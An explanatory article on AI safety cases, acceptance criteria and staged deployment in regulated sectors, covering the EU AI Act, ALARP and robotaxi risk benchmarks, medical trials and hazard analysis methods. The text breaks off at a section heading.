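# Safety cases and staged deployment of AI systems in regulated sectors

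## What safety cases and staged deployment are, and who asks for them

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps that increase its exposure or autonomy, with a decision before each step about whether to proceed. Nuclear operators, oil companies, railways and armed forces have written safety cases for decades, and drug makers have long tested new medicines on a few people before giving them to many. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) into cars, hospital software and banking systems now borrow both practices, in part because regulators ask for them.

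A safety case sets out the reasons for allowing a system to be used. Staged deployment limits the harm if those reasons turn out to be wrong, and each stage provides evidence that can improve the safety case for the next.

### A walk to school

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that supports the claim, and evidence (the tests, analyses or records on which the argument rests). Suppose two parents wrote a small safety case for letting their nine-year-old walk to school alone. Their claim is that the walk is safe enough on school mornings by one particular route. Their argument is that the main road is the only serious danger, and that the child will cross it only where a warden stops the traffic. Their evidence is the warden's timetable and twelve walks together on which the child stopped at every kerb.

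Engineers also define a hazard as a state of the system that could lead to harm in some circumstances, such as the child standing at the main road with no warden there. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, here perhaps the risk that a car mounts the pavement. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. An example would be that the warden does not work on Fridays. The parents can answer this defeater by walking along on Fridays, or they can limit their claim to four mornings a week instead of five.

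After twelve walks together, careful parents would use staged deployment to prepare a child to walk alone. In the first week, the child might call out when to cross while a parent makes the real decision. In the second, the parent might follow fifty metres behind, and in the third, the child might go alone and phone on arrival. Each stage is separated from the next by a gate, a decision point with criteria for going on, holding or going back. For example, five mornings without a missed kerb might be enough to go on. The first week is an example of shadow mode, in which a system runs on live inputs while its outputs affect nobody. A hospital uses shadow mode when it runs a new scan-reading program on today's patients without showing doctors the results, which is called a silent trial in medicine.

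Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, repeat a much-cited definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to justify acceptable safety for "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they presume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. On their account, neither test results nor a record of good practice is a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a company board or a regulator uses it to make a yes-or-no decision. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. "Assurance case" is the wider term for arguments of this kind about any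 property, such as security.

### Windscale, Piper Alpha and the move away from rule books

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry's response to the October 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, which released radioactive material over the surrounding country. They date that response to 1965.

The offshore oil industry came to the idea a generation later. On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform was designed for oil, and after its owners added gas processing, the walls between its modules could still hold back a fire but not a blast.

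Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The regime at the time relied on detailed equipment regulations and on inspectors who checked platforms against them. Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, showing that they had found the major hazards and brought them under control. He also recommended moving oversight from the energy ministry, which had an interest in production, to the national safety regulator. New regulations made offshore safety cases compulsory in 1992.

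The old offshore regime was largely prescriptive, meaning that the rules stated what an operator had to install or do. An inspector can check compliance with a list, and a small firm knows when it has done enough. But such rules cover only the accidents their writers had in mind. A platform's walls, valves and lifeboats can all pass inspection even if nobody has asked what an explosion in the new gas module would do to the control room next door.

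Goal-based regulation sets the required result and leaves the operator to choose how to achieve it and to show that the chosen method is sufficient. The reason, according to Habli and colleagues, is that the people who build and run a system are best placed to decide how to make it safe, especially in fast-changing industries where prescriptive standards would lag behind the technology. The drawbacks are that the party with the most to gain writes the safety argument and that the regulator needs staff who can find the flaws in it.

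British railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. Owners of high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Both adopted them in response to disasters rather than measurements of how well safety cases work, and critics still say there is little evidence that they do.

### Where AI strains both approaches

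Neural networks cause difficulties for both design rules and goal-based regulation. Design rules suit things an inspector can measure, such as a fire wall. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour by adjusting a vast set of numbers to fit examples, and no line of its code states how it will treat a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Design rules therefore have little to specify. Goal-based regulation seems a better fit, but it assumes that the operator understands the system better than anyone else does. Learned behaviour weakens that assumption, because developers know their training data and test scores but often cannot say which features of an image the network relies on.

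An AI safety case therefore relies more on testing and on controls around the model. Habli and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for that recommendation during training. The safety case has to connect the clinical hazard to the training penalty, and a reader would want test results showing that the penalty worked.

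Open environments are a further difficulty because, as Habli and colleagues point out, long-established safety standards assume a high degree of control over a system and its surroundings. A robotaxi company cannot control the street as a nuclear operator controls a reactor hall. One remedy is to narrow the safety claim to certain conditions. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system is designed to work. A company can argue that its ADS is safe on dry city streets and make no claim about snow. Human oversight is the other traditional remedy, but people oversee less as machines take over more of the task. Habli and colleagues also warn that even where a person remains in charge, the workplace culture may discourage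 that person from disagreeing with the machine.

Engineers rarely modify a reactor, but a software company may change its product every month. A system's performance can also change because its inputs, users or surroundings have changed, which is called drift. A safety argument made a year ago may therefore no longer hold for the current version or the hospital using it. Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case for a large AI model. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus some additional training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

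That sketch concerns a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can be built into many different products. Its maker cannot describe in any detail where it will be used, because there will be thousands of settings. Habli and colleagues separate arguments about such a model's capabilities from arguments about a particular product that contains it, and they want a safety case to connect the two.

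Specialists disagree about when work on a safety case should begin. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that recent safety cases for the most capable models rely mostly on tests of the finished system, run shortly before release, that found nothing dangerous. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only one part of the argument. They want a safety case to start with the design and continue until the operator retires the system. The objection is strong for car and device makers, which choose sensors, data and fallback systems long before the final tests. A hospital software firm that buys a finished language model would find it harder to act on, because the firm cannot see how the seller trained the model.

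### Four ways regulators act

Many regulators of AI products never use the term "safety case", although it appears in United Nations rules for automated driving. What a company must show, and when, depends more on which of four methods the regulator uses than on whether it uses the term. One product can be subject to several of these methods.

Approval before sale is the most familiar form of oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including AI software, before companies may sell them. The agency has the most leverage before the sale, but the product may soon change, so it can approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan describes changes the company may later make without a new application.

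California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing automated cars with a human driver on board, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The company plans the stages, but it needs the state's approval to enter each one.

Bank supervisors mostly oversee the firm rather than the product. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects banks to have rules and practices for validating, approving and monitoring their models, known as model risk management, and examines how well they follow them. It does not approve every model a bank uses to spot fraud or score borrowers. Aviation and rail authorities similarly examine a company's safety management system, its standing processes for finding, controlling and reviewing risk.

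A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator gives a firm guidance or temporary relief from some rules. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the idea first emerged in British financial technology regulation in 2016, when the Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox. Studies suggest that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty, according to Marcelin. A firm leaves a sandbox with advice and test results that it can use in an application, but leaving does not in itself give it a licence to sell.

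### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines parts of all four methods and applies across sectors. It is broadly goal-based. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a plain-language account of the law, describes requirements that specify results and leave the technical solutions to industry standards and codes of practice. The most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems.

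*Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies to a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, where the product falls under the laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale. Much AI medical software is high-risk for this reason. The second applies to systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and filtering job applications. An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider, the Act's term for the maker, must document that judgement, and systems that profile people are never exempt.

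The first route became narrower in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. There will be disputes about which systems this exclusion covers. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026), which appeared before the amendment, discusses a program that predicts when a camera on a medical device production line will need maintenance. The paper classes the program as a safety component because a failure could let defective devices through. Under the new text, its maker could reply that the program only optimises maintenance, and the answer would depend on how directly a failure endangers patients.

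The central duty is risk management, and the text of *Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, overlaps heavily with a safety case. The provider must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse;
- remove or reduce those risks by design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and where appropriate train the organisations that use the system;
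- bring the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, to a level "judged to be acceptable";
- test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance.

Article 9 gives no number for "acceptable", so a provider has to find a target elsewhere and justify it. Providers also have duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor it and assign a competent person to oversee it.

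### Conformity assessment and product law

Before a system is sold, it goes through a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets legal requirements. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the provider of a biometric system choose between an internal check and a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products, but only if the provider has fully applied the official European standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. For every other Annex III use, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider checks the system itself. A lender's scoring model can therefore reach the market without the independent review that Buhl and colleagues treat as a normal step in using a safety case, although the authorities can still investigate later.

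A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the American PCCP.

AI inside regulated products must also satisfy product law, and the Act divides those products into two lists. Medical devices are on the first, Section A of Annex I. Both laws apply to them, but the maker follows the device law's procedure and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. Chakraborty and Setty describe the device regulation as the specific law and the AI Act as the general one, with risk management as a main area of overlap. The two laws' terms do not quite match. A "user" in device law is the person operating the device, while a "deployer" under the AI Act can be a whole hospital. The amendment requires the Commission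 to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that duplicate AI duties can be removed.

Cars, aircraft and trains are on the second list, Section B, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. Very little of the Act applies to these products directly. Their own sector laws are supposed to add equivalent requirements eventually, and the Commission must write those for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028. A robotaxi company therefore looks mainly to vehicle law, while a maker of diagnostic software has to consult both the Act and its own sector's law.

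### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission acknowledges that the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had already missed an August 2025 deadline. The delay shows a weakness of goal-based law. Firms and assessors were reluctant to start without an agreed account of what would satisfy the goals.

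| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

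As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. This gives makers a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, including those that would make a product safer.

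### Sandboxes and real-world testing in the Act

The Act's sandboxes let a provider develop and test a system in a controlled setting for a limited time before sale, under a plan agreed with the authority. They may include tests in real conditions. The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to open a Union-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority access for smaller firms. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a pilot project in which the agency simulated a sandbox. Marcelin notes that researchers see problems of design, fragmentation and timing. The timing is tight because a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day leaves firms four months before the Annex III duties begin.

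Providers may also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need a testing plan, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* defines as a document covering aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring. According to the European Commission's summary, a test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The people involved must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the results. That last condition is much easier to meet for a loan score, which a clerk can set aside, than for an insulin dose that has already been given. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, but if it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, so a test can start without anyone having reviewed the plan.

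Until 2026 this option covered only Annex III uses. The amendment extends it to Section A products such as medical devices, though product law's existing rules for trials still apply. It lets member states decide whether to allow such tests for cars, aircraft and machinery. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework with a compulsory testing plan and notify the Commission.

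## Setting the safety target

The AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a developer has to write down what would count as safe enough before arguing that a system meets that standard. Engineers call this statement an acceptance criterion, for example "Our robotaxis will injure no more people per million miles than human drivers do on the same streets." The statement "Our robotaxis are safe" would not qualify, because no test result could contradict it.

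Car makers can start from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design falls short. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a developer following the standard picks a benchmark, derives from it the maximum acceptable residual risk for each harm, and then chooses tests with a pass mark for each. A developer who chooses the tests first may end up fitting the target to them.

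A safety target can cover the whole fleet or a single situation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls these "global" and "scenario-based" criteria, and notes that checking a global criterion takes data from real operation, which a developer lacks before release. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the global figure by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the result, then adding up the scenarios. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 1,000 times per million miles, the system hits the child once in 10,000 such events, and half of those collisions cause an injury. That scenario adds 0.05 injuries per million miles. The estimate tends to be too low because it omits scenarios nobody thought of.

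### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as equivalent. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 judgment that defined the test. The employer weighs the risk against the burden of averting it in money, time and trouble, and may omit a measure only if the burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit.

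HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds upper and lower limits to that test. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, people may tolerate the risk if it is ALARP. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because risks in most British industries are well below them.

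The limits would hardly constrain a robotaxi company either. Road crashes kill roughly 1,600 people a year in Britain, or about 1 in 40,000. If automated cars replaced every human driver and killed four times as many people, the average person's risk would still be at about the limit for the public. Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on the ALARP test.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The benefit of eliminating the explosion is the number of casualties, times the value of preventing each (in 2003 prices), times 1/100,000, times 25.

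| Casualties in one explosion | Value of preventing each | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which rises with the risk. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

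Suppose the only available fix costs £200,000. On the original estimates this is above the ceiling, so the company would not have to buy it. But HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the explosion is three times as likely as the analysts thought, the ceiling rises to about £278,000 and the company has to buy the fix. The developer of a neural network will often know less about its failure rates than a chemical engineer knows about a plant's.

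The evidence for ALARP is mostly a record of the further measures a company considered and why it rejected each one. HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from established good practice, so for many hazards good practice determines what is required without any calculation. AI developers have less established practice to follow. The disproportion factor is also vague. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, suggested an upper value of 10 for major chemical hazards but conceded that it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise with risk.

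### At least as safe as what exists

Railway engineers often use a French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), meaning "overall at least as good". A new signalling system has to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The evidence is the old system's accident record, or the criteria that regulators accepted for a comparable system. Similarly, under US medical device law, many devices reach the market after the maker shows they are as safe and effective as one already on sale.

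The rule works well when there is an obvious predecessor. A driverless metro line can be compared with the same line under human drivers, but a robotaxi has no established automated predecessor, so its maker has to choose whether to compare it with taxis, private cars or perhaps buses. The word "overall" also allows a gain in one place to offset a loss in another. A related rule in ISO 21448, minimal endogenous mortality, needs no predecessor because it ties the limit to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. This limit is fixed but unrelated to how safe the technology could be.

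### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

Vehicle regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly require the "absence of unreasonable risk", according to safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). To support a claim that their vehicles meet this requirement, companies present hazard analyses, test results and evidence that they followed technical standards. The robotaxi company Waymo judges the absence of unreasonable risk by twelve criteria of its own, and acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy* that the industry has no consensus on how to support the claim.

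In practice, American regulators often establish unreasonable risk by identifying a defect, such as brakes that fail or a car that drives into floodwater. Koopman objects in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a car can crash more often than its rivals and never face a recall, because nobody can identify a defect. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The streets would be more dangerous than they are now, yet there might be no defect to fix.

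European rules use a human driver as the benchmark. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) found that under both the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven" manual vehicle. Neither text defines risk itself, so a manufacturer could in principle compare crashes, traffic offences or something else. German law is even less clear, because some passages, read literally, forbid any danger to life, one accepts the risk typical of local traffic, and another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

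Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted a draft regulation in January 2026 requiring automated driving systems both to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same human-driver benchmark, which British courts already apply to people. The Act also requires roads to be safer overall with the vehicles than they would be without them.

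A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But accident statistics do not sort drivers by how careful they are, so nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful drivers. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to assess driving behaviour instead, such as vehicle control, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic rules. It rejects a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to yield significant results, police crash data are uneven between areas, and crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

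Those are good reasons, but the behavioural test depends on the government's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will produce the same results as careful drivers. Good behaviour on a test route is weaker evidence for a machine than for a human candidate, because a driving examiner can't assume that the machine would recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, as a person would.

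### Positive risk balance and its baseline

Positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made it a condition of licensing in 2017, and Koopman and Widen describe it as the German car industry's guiding principle. The evidence is a comparison of crash or injury rates, and its main weakness is the choice of human baseline. A new robotaxi driven on city streets in fair weather will look safe compared with the average American car, which is about 12 years old and also travels on icy rural roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

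New safety equipment can also hide a poor automated driver. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than average only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, even though switching on automated driving makes each car more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy. A fair baseline would therefore be a person driving an equally modern car.

Waymo's record holds up fairly well against that objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. The newness of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. Waymo supplied the driving data for that study, but an independent study published in July 2026 also favors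 Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. These results may not hold for other companies or for Waymo's next software version. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as the exception, which suggests they may not even hold across cities. Measuring death rates also takes far more miles than measuring rates of minor crashes.

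### When the total falls but one group loses

Suppose that human drivers injure 100 people a year in a town, and that an automated fleet doing the same journeys would injure 50.

| People injured each year | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | up 50% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 20 | down 75% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | down 50% |

The fleet has a positive risk balance and passes GAMAB if the comparison covers all road users together. It would fail a recommendation in a 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, that no category of road user should face more risk even if the total falls. Britain's draft principles would forbid a "disproportionate increase" for any group. A lawyer could argue either way about whether ten more injured pedestrians are disproportionate when sixty other people escape injury. Under ALARP, the developer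 would have to show the cost of protecting the pedestrians, for instance by driving more slowly near crossings.

Giving pedestrians extra weight in a single score does not resolve the problem. If each injured pedestrian counts as *w* other people, human drivers score 80 + 20*w* and the fleet scores 20 + 30*w*. The fleet scores worse only if *w* is greater than 6. Someone who set *w* at 3 would still approve the fleet, even though it injures more pedestrians. Koopman rejects weighted scores for this reason and prefers separate minimum requirements, all of which a system has to meet.

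Analysts need rates for each group as well as shares of the total. If pedestrian injuries fell from 20 to 15 while total injuries fell from 100 to 50, the pedestrian share would rise from 20% to 30% even though walking had become safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This method needs no mileage data, but it cannot show whether any rate rose or fell, as the paper acknowledges.

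The town is hypothetical, and Waymo's published results show the opposite pattern. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, with larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. But those groups are broad, and a fleet could protect pedestrians in general and still do badly with wheelchair users or road workers.

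### Is "better than human" enough?

Some people would release a system as soon as it beats the average human driver. The most cited version of this view is that even a 10% improvement justifies deployment, because people die while waiting for a better system. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a treatment that works so well that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year. Supporters of this view also point out that a stricter standard is hard to define. Companies told the British government that nobody had defined "higher than careful and competent" in measurable terms, and the government expects that such a standard would delay the benefits.

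Others want more than a better average, for three reasons. First, courts judge a driver on the crash in question. Koopman and Widen observe that a person who has saved 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide", and they would hold a car that runs a red light to the same rule. Second, identical software can fail everywhere at once, for example after a bad update or during a power cut, so a good record may not predict the next year. Third, more driving could offset the gain in safety. If robotaxis cut injuries per mile by 20% but are so cheap that people travel 30% more miles, total injuries rise by 4%.

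Public opinion also matters. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study in which people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them at a hundred times as safe. British research found that promising more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. These answers come from people who have mostly not used the technology, and may change once they have.

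Both sides use the medical comparison. Schneier also quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as automated driving has caused. That argument is weak, because trial monitors compare deaths between the treated and untreated groups, and people die in both. The neurosurgeon's analogy is also flawed, because patients in a trial give consent and an independent board usually watches the results, whereas a pedestrian has agreed to nothing and the company often holds the data.

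The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Koopman sees no reason to hold back an imperfect system once it meets every minimum requirement, including doing no worse than human drivers overall. The camps differ on whether a large gain in total safety can excuse failing another requirement. Minimum requirements for particular groups seem justified, since the people who bear the extra risk are often not the ones who benefit. But a rule that no group may ever do worse is too strict to apply mechanically. If an analyst checks 20 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, one group will on average appear to do worse by chance. A developer should therefore name the groups in advance and state how large an increase in risk would stop the release.

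### Benefit, risk and current care in medicine

A medical device often exposes a patient to risk in order to help that same patient. American and European device laws therefore weigh risk against benefit and require the maker to supply clinical evidence of both. Suppose a program that reads breast scans finds 10 more cancers per 10,000 women but also calls back 200 more healthy women for further tests. Reviewers have no formula for comparing the two, so they have to judge whether the benefit of earlier treatment outweighs the harm from the extra tests and worry. Their judgment also depends on how the program is used, because an error rate that is tolerable in a program that flags scans for a second look may be unacceptable in one that sends patients home.

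Researchers often compare a new system with current care through a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the system is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose doctors detect 90% of cancers, the system detects 89%, and the researchers set a margin of three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the system is non-inferior. A smaller trial with the same detection rates might give an interval from 4 points worse to 2 points better, which extends past the margin and so would not show non-inferiority.

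Choosing the margin is difficult. A margin of three percentage points allows up to 300 more missed cancers for every 10,000 women with the disease, so the researchers need to say what patients get in return, such as faster results. Losses can also accumulate. If each new program is tested against the previous one and its detection rate is two points lower, detection falls from 90% to 84% over three generations, even though every program passes its trial. "Current care" is ambiguous too, since a program may perform worse than a specialist centre but better than a clinic with no radiologist.

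### Why finance has no single target

Car makers can use injuries and deaths as a common, if imperfect, measure of safety. Banks have no comparable measure because their models can harm different parties in different ways. A credit model can lose the bank money, refuse a reliable borrower or lend to someone who cannot repay. A fraud model that blocks more stolen payments will usually block more honest ones too. A trading model may be profitable for its owner but worsen a market crash if many firms use similar models.

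Finance has numerical standards for some of these harms. International capital rules, for example, base one widely used measure of loan losses on a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. This standard protects a bank's depositors and creditors, but it doesn't measure whether the bank treated a rejected applicant fairly.

Even fairness to borrowers cannot be measured by one number. Suppose 5% of applicants in one group would default and 10% in another. A model that predicted every default correctly, and rejected only those applicants, would make no errors but would approve 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. Equalising the rates would mean refusing reliable borrowers or approving people who would default. A bank therefore sets separate limits for losses, errors and unequal treatment. Banks also usually examine a model more closely when more depends on it.

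## Finding the hazards and writing the argument

To argue that a system meets its safety target, a developer must find out how the system could cause harm, then connect each hazard to evidence that the hazard is under control. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the small example of a self-driving car's program for detecting stop signs. A camera films the road, and a neural network draws a box around each sign and labels it. A database tracks nearby objects, and a decision program controls the brakes.

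### Three ways to look for hazards

Without a systematic method, people listing what might go wrong will mostly list accidents they have heard of. Engineers therefore use methods that require them to examine a system piece by piece.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military adopted in the 1940s, starts with a system's components. Analysts list the ways each one can fail and what each failure would do to the whole system. Many also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. But a deadly failure that is rare and easily detected might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, below a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so careful analysts also consider severity on its own.

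FMEA works for the car's lens, cables and power supply because their makers keep failure records. The neural network consists of millions of adjustable numbers, which don't break as parts do. An analyst can write "misses a sign" in the table but cannot say which internal fault would cause it.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the flows between parts. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each flow. For the messages from the neural network to the decision program, "no" could mean that the network misses a stop sign, "more" that it reports an advertising board as a sign, and "late" that its report arrives when the car is too close to stop. "Other than" could mean that the network places a slip-road sign on the motorway, so that the car brakes in fast traffic. The method is well suited to learned components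 because the team does not need to know why the network makes these mistakes.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a way to find hazards by examining how a system is controlled. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

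Suppose the car brakes for a stop sign and, as it creeps forward, the sign passes out of the camera's view. The database has limited room, so it deletes objects that are out of view. The decision program now has no record of the stop sign and releases the brakes before the car has stopped. An analyst using STPA would find this hazard by asking what could end the braking command too soon, but one using FMEA could easily overlook it because every part worked as specified.

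| Method | Starting point | Typical finding for the stop-sign program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part | A dirty lens hides the sign | A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates |
| HAZOP | Each flow | The report of a sign comes too late | The team has to think of the circumstances itself |
| STPA | Each command | The brakes release before the car stops | It takes a lot of work and gives no probabilities |

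A HAZOP is often enough for a single component with clear inputs and outputs. STPA is worth the extra work when several programs and people share control.

### Where learned behaviour breaks the older methods

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a traditional safety case assumes that engineers design the system to a precise specification, that the same inputs produce the same outputs, and that the design stays fixed after certification. But developers of modern AI systems discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds on someone else's language model, the supplier may change it without notice. Many AI tasks also have no agreed right answer, so developers instead show that a system does no worse than whatever people used before.

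That account fits language models better than it fits the stop-sign detector. Once its developers have fixed the network's weights, the detector normally gives the same answer for the same image, and a sign is either there or not. But the developers still have labelled pictures instead of a written specification.

Fault trees also work less well for neural networks. In a fault tree, an engineer traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. If two independent sensors each fail 5% of the time, both fail together 0.25% of the time. But two neural networks trained on similar pictures may both miss the same half-hidden sign, so multiplying their error rates would make the car look far safer than it is. A developer can still list the hazards that a network's outputs could create, but tracing them to causes inside the network is much harder.

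### Writing the argument down

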